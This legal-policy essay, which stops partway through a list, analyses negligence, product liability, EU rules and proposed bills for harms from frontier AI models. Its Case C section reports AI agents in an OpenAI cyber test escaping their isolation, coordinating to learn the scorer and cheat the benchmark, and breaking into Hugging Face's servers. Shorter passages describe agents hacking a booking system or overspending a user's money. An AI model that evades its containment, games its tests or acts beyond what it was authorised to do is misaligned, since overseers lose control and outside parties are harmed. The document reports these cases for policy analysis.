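# Liability for harms caused by frontier AI models, and waiting periods before their release

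## How frontier models cause harm and why their developers may not bear the cost

Liability and waiting periods are two proposals for making the developers of the most capable AI models bear more of the risk they create. A liability rule makes a developer pay for damage after its model has caused it. A waiting period makes a developer wait a minimum time before release, so that its own staff, outside experts or a regulator can test the model and fix the problems they find. Supporters of both argue that a company that releases a powerful model early collects the revenue, while much of any harm falls on people who had no say in the release.

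### Models, developers and deployers

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on data. Liability and waiting periods mostly concern general-purpose models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week.

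A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early policy paper, also includes danger in the definition, saying that frontier models "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". That wording is hard to use in a statute because nobody can apply it with confidence until someone has built and tested the model.

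The EU AI Act distinguishes the model, which is at its core a set of weights, from the AI system, which is a particular set-up that puts the model to some use. This matches a division of labour in the industry, although *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, calls the distinction "somewhat artificial". The developer trains the model, and a deployer builds it into a product, such as a shop's helpdesk or a law firm's research tool, or runs it for others. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT.

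Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). A developer can check that figure, but LawAI expects the threshold to become outdated as more efficient training methods produce models below it that outperform today's best. The law also has a category for catastrophic risk, which starts at harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

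Several parties may stand between the developer and an injured person. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists a cloud provider, a company that customised the model, and the user who gave it a task. It also describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task step by step with software tools, to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user never asked for a hack, and the customer who lost a place had no dealings with the developer.

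### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on servers under its control and sells access through a website or a programming interface. It can inspect requests, block some of them, close an account, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Withdrawing the model later does not affect copies already downloaded.

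In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in on its own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first sent the attacker's commands to hosted frontier models for analysis. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to be sent to an outside provider. A hosted model's filters can therefore block victims as well as attackers, and either can avoid those filters by running an open-weight model.

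### The developer's sums and everyone else's

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that produced it. The usual example is factory smoke, which the neighbours breathe while the owner earns money from selling the goods.

Suppose that releasing a model three months early would bring its developer $100 million in extra profit, and would also create a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $20 billion. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Suppose too that the developer would end up paying only a tenth of the damage, because some victims cannot prove what happened and others never sue. It then weighs $100 million of profit against $20 million of expected cost, and releases. In symbols, the developer goes ahead when

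G > s × p × H

where G is its gain, p the probability of the accident, H the size of the harm and s the share of the harm that it expects to pay. Liability raises s. A waiting period gives people time to lower p or H, and it takes the choice of an immediate release away from the developer.

These invented figures omit the benefit of early release to users, only part of which the developer captures in its prices. If users would gain another $150 million from having the model three months sooner, the total gain is $250 million against $200 million of expected harm, and the early release is worthwhile. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm, and still collected only $100 million, would hold the model back. The externality argument therefore shows that a developer's private calculation can differ from society's, but not that every release comes too early.

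Also, s is never quite zero. A developer whose model hurts people may lose customers and spend money on repairs. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed some of its training runs and accepted tighter controls that slowed its research.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some rules, such as speed limits and building permits, apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Lawyers call these *ex ante* rules, and a waiting period before a model's release is one. Liability is an *ex post* rule, which leaves people free to act as they choose but makes them pay for any damage they cause.

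*Frontier AI Regulation* argues mainly for acting before harm occurs, through safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and enforcement that might extend to licences. It argues that catching up later would be difficult because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, people find ways to misuse a model after it is deployed, and capabilities spread from one developer to others.

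Supporters of liability also want to change developers' conduct before harm occurs. As Axios puts the argument, a developer that expects to pay for harm has a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. The developer also knows its model better than any official, and a liability rule lets it decide which precautions are worth the money.

Officials who write rules in advance have little evidence to help them decide what to look for. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Testing before release has also become less reliable, they report, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A court that rules after the event can examine an actual injury, but it cannot undo a death, and victims receive only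 as much money as somebody is able to pay.

### Four cases

A frontier model can lead to someone being injured in several ways, and the differences between them matter for both liability rules and waiting periods. Four of these ways are labelled with letters here to make them easier to tell apart.

| Case | Who suffers the harm | Who acts between developer and victim | What the developer can still control |
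|---|---|---|---|
| A: a chatbot user comes to self-harm | The user and the user's family | Often nobody | Conversations, filters, the account |
| B: a criminal uses a hosted model | Strangers | The criminal | Conversations, filters, the account |
| C: a developer's own agent breaks into another company during a test | The other company and its customers | Nobody | The whole test |
| D: someone modifies downloaded weights | Strangers | Whoever modified or ran the model | Nothing, once the copy is out |

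**Case A.** Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents, a California couple, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies causing the death and points to what it calls the boy's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Other families have since sued. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Each of these accounts comes from one side of a lawsuit. Case A is distinctive because the victim is the developer's own user and the harm comes about through a vulnerable person's state of mind, which makes its cause hard to isolate.

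**Case B.** Here the user harms somebody else. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack, and she objects to what the chatbot told a user. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after it was flagged for concerning behaviour, but had not told the police, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Several victims and families have sued, and the province has sued in California. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings. The province objects to how OpenAI handled a warning that only a developer hosting its own model would have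 had.

Cases A and B can overlap. In August 2025, a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself, and lawyers allege that ChatGPT had worsened his mental health crisis.

**Case C.** In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym, and it had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work cut off from the internet and mostly from one another, but they got past both restrictions. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August states that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, which no person had directed them to do.

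METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the records at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

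The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an attempt to obtain test solutions. METR concluded a month later that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

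Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets with apparent links to the benchmarks. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, but it found no tampering with the public models on its platform. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. The incident caused no physical damage.

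OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on the 19th. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged a related test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

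Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly released on 9 July, also took part. The prototype's role matters for any waiting period that runs only until release. It also matters for existing law, because the EU AI Act essentially covers models on the EU market, and LawAI considers the Act's application to purely internal models uncertain.

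The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days on site, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact the findings, although METR reports no undisclosed redactions important to its conclusions. The scale of the attack is well supported, but the agents' motives are a matter of interpretation, and much of the detail about earlier warnings comes from the company that is now a defendant.

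California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. He counts the attack as one of at least 80 incidents, including losses of control that harmed nobody outside the company. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. The state wants court orders and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that METR used in its investigation. A court might count violations differently, and the orders could cost OpenAI far more. But the penalties would not repay Hugging Face for its clean-up; to recover that money, it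 would need its own claim under the ordinary law of negligence or product liability.

**Case D** is hypothetical. A gang downloads an open-weight model, trains it until it stops refusing criminal requests, and uses it to break into a hospital's payroll system. The developer earns nothing from the gang, sees none of its requests and has no account to close. A cloud company may have rented the gang its computers without knowing what ran on them. The hospital may never learn which model the attackers used. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when it could not tell whether a hosted model or an open-weight one had powered the agents on its servers. It found out because OpenAI traced the activity and came forward. The developer in case D could not do the same because it would have no records of the gang's activity.

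## What a victim must prove under negligence and product liability law

Hugging Face would have to sue OpenAI in tort to recover its clean-up costs. Tort law lets an injured person claim money for a wrong without relying on a contract or a crime. In the United States it is made mainly by state judges, who may decide the same facts differently from one state to another. Most private suits over injuries from AI models rely on claims of negligence and product liability. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and it must pay for the harm that failure causes. Under product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes.

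### Duty and breach

A negligence claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that courts award money for that kind of harm.

A company's duty of care is rarely in doubt when its own activity physically injures someone. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no contract. Duty is harder to establish when the complaint is that the company failed to act, because the common law generally does not require anyone to control another person or to warn of that person's plans. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously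 threatens.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need a similar exception for their claim that OpenAI should have called the police. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people in the shooter's conversations and recommended telling the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators, which OpenAI denies. One objection to such an exception is that a therapist knows one patient well, while a chatbot company would have to set a reporting threshold for hundreds of millions of users, and a low threshold would send the police to many people who posed no danger. That objection is weaker if trained staff had already read and assessed the conversations. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooting through ChatGPT's replies,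 and that claim does not depend on a duty to warn.

For breach, the best-known test is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < p × H

where B is the cost of the precaution, and p and H are again the probability and size of the harm. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, p stands for the reduction in probability.

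Suppose a developer's cyber tests carry a 5 per cent chance that its agents will escape and do $100 million of damage to other companies. Better network isolation would cost $2 million and cut that chance to 1 per cent. That would reduce expected harm by $4 million (4 per cent of $100 million), so under the formula the developer is negligent if it doesn't improve the isolation. Paying people to watch every run around the clock would cost another $3 million and cut the chance to half a per cent. That would reduce expected harm by only $500,000, so the formula does not require it.

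If this developer expected to pay only a tenth of any damage, the network isolation would cost it $2 million and save it only $400,000. Negligence law is supposed to correct this incentive by making the developer pay the whole $100 million when it skips a precaution it should have taken.

Courts seldom have figures like these. A jury usually decides what a reasonable company would have done, with help from expert witnesses, industry practice and safety statutes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a court motion that describes eight ChatGPT suits. Four of them use a version of this argument, called negligence per se. The plaintiff's task is harder where no statute applies. Ryan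 Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, expects that plaintiffs will have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms for all four are still emerging. But a developer cannot excuse itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

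Breach is easier to describe in case C, the attack on Hugging Face, than in a dispute over what a chatbot should have told a distressed user. The agents broke restrictions that OpenAI itself had set, and a jury would also hear about the warnings of June 2026. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a computer worm escaping from a developer's test and damaging machines around the world. They thought it plausible that existing law would hold the developer liable.

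### Causation and other people's acts

The plaintiff must next show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. OpenAI disputes this in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company claims that Raine began having suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used the chatbot, and that people around him ignored his appeals for help. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

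None of this would defeat the claim on its own, because a harm can have several causes. California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They may also divide the fault, so if a jury valued a loss at $10 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on the injured person, the defendant would owe $7 million.

OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. Misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could have expected it, and a rule against a particular use is evidence that the company did expect it. The family's lawyer says that Raine used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

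In case B, a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the victim, which courts call an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have published so many warnings about misuse of their models that they would struggle to argue this. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have shielded gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or too hard to administer.

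In the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument is strongest if the user asked questions that a library book would answer and gave no sign of his purpose. It is weaker if the conversation revealed a plan, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can respond to what a user reveals. It helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs that OpenAI had already closed an account over the risk of violence, but they must still show that calling the police eight months before the shooting would probably have prevented it.

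Agents raise a further problem, because neither the user nor the developer may have foreseen the particular steps that led to the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a proposal to ask instead whether that general type of misbehaviour was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty of care but objects that it does not divide the blame between user and developer. He proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

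Case C involves no outside user, so there is nobody to share that blame. OpenAI also could not defend itself simply by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising its autonomy as a standalone defence. The company could still dispute whether it was careless and how much damage the agents did.

### Losses of money alone

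Case C becomes difficult at the fourth element, damage. American courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a leak from a gas storage site drove residents from their homes. Without a limit like this, one accident could make a company liable to every supplier, employee and customer who lost money as a result.

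Hugging Face would be most likely to recover its clean-up costs if a court treated the intrusion as damage to its machines or data. Courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data is damaged property, and here the physical machines still worked. A customer who lost only a day's business would have a weaker claim than Hugging Face.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of a break-in sue for the cost of responding to it. But the Act requires intentional access and excludes claims for negligent software design. Because no person directed the attack, OpenAI would argue that nobody had the necessary intent.

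Purely financial harm may become common as agents handle money. Yao reports that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A user like him might have a contract claim against the agent's provider if the terms of service allow one, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a negligence claim.

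### Whether a model is a product

A product liability claimant can sometimes win without proving that the maker was careless, but must show that a product caused the harm. As of 2024, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, the few courts that had considered the question had mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. Courts have been especially reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in the book were not a product, although the book itself was.

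Social media companies have similarly argued that their platforms are services rather than products. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the judge handling more than 2,000 federal suits over teenage addiction to social media looked instead at how each feature functions and allowed claims of negligent design to proceed. Under that approach, a missing age check can be a defect even though it is intangible.

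*Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended this reasoning to a chatbot, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) both note that she also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying the underlying technology. A developer may therefore face a product claim over an app that another company runs.

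At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but do not have to. OpenAI still argues in the Florida State University suits that ChatGPT is not a product.

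In case C, a product claim would be weak even if every court followed Conway. Product liability mainly concerns goods that a company has put on the market, which OpenAI had not done with the prototype behind most of the attack. Hugging Face would do better to rely on negligence.

### What counts as a safer design

A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, such as a cracked bolt, or because of its design or inadequate warnings. Manufacturing flaws have no obvious counterpart in an AI model, because all copies of it are identical, so plaintiffs mostly challenge the design and the warnings.

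Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that *Raine* includes such a claim. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. In many states, a plaintiff using this test must identify a reasonable alternative design, which is a safer version that the maker could have adopted at an acceptable cost. California lets plaintiffs use either test. If they choose the second and show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

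A design defect is harder to identify in a model than in a car, where an engineer can point to a badly placed fuel tank. Nobody wrote the model's replies, and a plaintiff cannot point to a faulty weight among its billions. Retraining the model to stop one sort of reply may also change others. Plaintiffs therefore concentrate on the software and business choices around the model, which K&L Gates lists as guardrails, defaults, escalation pathways and marketing. In case A, the alternative design could be an age check, a filter that ends a conversation about methods of suicide, or an alert to a parent.

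An expert could test such a filter on the conversations in evidence and on a large sample of ordinary ones, repeating each test because a model's replies vary. If the filter stopped 95 of every 100 dangerous exchanges and wrongly interrupted one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would interrupt a million harmless conversations out of a billion, including some with people the chatbot was helping. The plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would accept those interruptions to stop the dangerous exchanges. In case B the choice is even harder, because a hunter, a novelist and a future killer can ask the same question about a gun.

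After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, Thubron reports, though a month later it relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics. The first change suggests that a different design was feasible, and the second suggests that it had drawbacks. Many courts would not let a jury treat the new restriction as proof of a defect, because companies might then delay repairs for fear that the repairs would be used against them. But California allows such evidence in product claims that do not depend on fault.

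### Section 230 and free speech

Internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Without Section 230, a website could be liable for every defamatory post by its users.

The text of a chatbot's reply is hard to attribute to somebody else, because the model composes it. Section 230 also does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information. The statute's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A developer has a better argument if the chatbot only reproduced a passage from a website, or if the complaint is about a user's own posts. Section 230 would be of little use in case C, since Hugging Face's complaint is about a break-in,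 not publication.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be a stronger defence. A state restricts speech when it makes a company pay damages for words, even in a private lawsuit. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights but declined at that early stage to hold that the output was speech. The case settled before the question was decided.

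Even if a chatbot's output is speech, it may be unprotected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Plaintiffs suing a chatbot company will rarely have such a concession. This gives them another reason to base their claims on a missing age check or a failure to close an account, which a court can fault without objecting to any idea.

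### Proving what happened inside the system

No one can yet trace most of a model's replies to a cause in its weights, but a court may not need such an explanation. Anat Lior, a law professor, gives Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event itself. The inference is easy because cars should always stop at red lights. It would work reasonably well in case C, since agents confined to a test should not reach another company's servers. It would be harder in case A, because no such simple rule covers a long conversation with a troubled teenager.

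The most useful evidence is often the conversation log, together with the developer's test results and internal messages. American plaintiffs can demand these through discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, but usually only if the suit survives the first motion to dismiss. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some victims will never reach discovery. A woman whose bank password was stolen, for example, may not know that the thief used AI.

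### Where the suits stood in early December 2026

*Raine* is part of a group of ChatGPT cases that a California judge brought together in San Francisco in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts twelve suits and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The order lets one court manage similar cases and prevents contradictory rulings on evidence. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, is defective or caused any of the deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law expects the suits it filed in October to join the group.

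The killing in Greenwich, Connecticut, led to two suits. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued in state court over her murder, and the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused in April 2026 because a design that encourages self-harm may not be the same as one that encourages violence against others. His ruling let both suits continue without deciding whether either estate should win.

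People affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting had filed 37 suits in the United States by early September, seven in April and 30 on 2 September. OpenAI asked the court that day to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them. It filed dozens of further motions later that month (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The location matters to the victims partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. British Columbia's government also chose to sue in California and wants OpenAI to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

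On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with limited redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) quotes her calling ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases". She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. That finding could help other plaintiffs obtain logs, but the order is about secrecy and does not determine whether OpenAI is liable.

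The Florida State University suits were at a similarly early stage. The plaintiffs amended their complaints after OpenAI's October motion, and on 25 November the company asked the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, and Florida had sued in June. Their main charge is that the company advertised its products as safe without good grounds, Bernard and Hendrix explain, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas later sued under its consumer-protection act, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In a deception case, a state generally does not have to prove that a design defect caused a particular person's injury, so the case is easier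 to win than *Raine*, but a victory would not necessarily compensate the families.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. American judges are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. EU member states must write the directive's rules into national law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier remains under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, unless a later update substantially modifies it.

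A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

The directive makes it easier to prove a case involving an opaque system. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect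 caused the damage.

Courts also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and, even after disclosure, proving them would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer would probably rely on this defence if its model did something that no known test would have revealed.

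The parents in case A could use these rules, which cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They would need to base their claim on the software's design, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In case B, a crime by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, but the victim still has to prove the defect. Hugging Face could not use the directive in case C, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It also does not cover purely economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination unless a harm it does cover has occurred too.

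A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Companies and other claimants outside the product directive must therefore rely on national fault rules without the proposed presumptions.

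### American bills on the product question

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue developers. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. States could keep stronger protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft includes similar product liability claims in a much larger package that would also end Section 230 and override some state AI laws.

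*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. The draft has the same general aim as the AI LEAD Act, but Blackburn's draft goes further by removing an existing defence for internet companies in general.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A developer could escape manufacturer status by proving that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Any developer, distributor or deployer that contributed to the harm could have to pay the victim in full and then recover a share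 from the others. If a deployer went bankrupt owing half of a $10 million award, the developer would have to cover that half.

The bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects and adds factors for courts to consider. They include whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether the developer prepared for foreseeable misuse, and whether its tests were thorough and independent. A developer would have to keep its test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any records the developer failed to produce would have counted against it. These provisions would help the plaintiff in case A, who may be unable to identify a flaw in the weights but could show that nobody had tested the model on long conversations with distressed teenagers.

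Several of the obstacles would remain under the bill. It requires proof of proximate cause, so a developer in case B could still blame the criminal. It also does not define "harm", which would probably leave each state's economic loss rule in place. A state law also cannot override Section 230 or the First Amendment. The bill treats a model's harmful outputs as part of the product, abandoning the distinction between design and ideas that Conway relied on in *Garcia*. Developers would therefore have a stronger free-speech objection to the bill than to the claims she allowed.

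Its definition of a frontier model is also loose. A model qualifies if it works across at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. Plaintiffs could argue that many ordinary chatbots meet that test, even if little computing power was used to train them.

Some scholars oppose passing a new statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that technology-specific laws become outdated, favour large incumbents and displace general principles that already work. *Garcia* partly supports him, because a judge applied product law to a chatbot without a new statute. The Future of Life Institute replies that existing law has given inconsistent results for software and left injured people without reliable remedies. The settlement in *Garcia* supports that complaint, because the next family to sue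 will have to argue again that a chatbot is a product. If appeals courts in the larger states soon hold that chatbots are products, a statute will add less. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and that the vast majority settle first, while developers release new models every few months.

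## Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic harm

Most of the claims described so far require the victim to show that a developer was careless or that its product was defective. Strict liability drops that requirement, so a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that this rule should apply to frontier models. He would also allow very large punitive damages, meaning money beyond what compensates the victim, after small accidents that could have been catastrophes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that adopts strict liability but not the punitive damages he proposes.

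### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. The doctrine is usually traced to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

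To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges often turn to the Restatements, summaries of case law that the American Law Institute publishes. They do not bind the courts, but many courts adopt them. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is;
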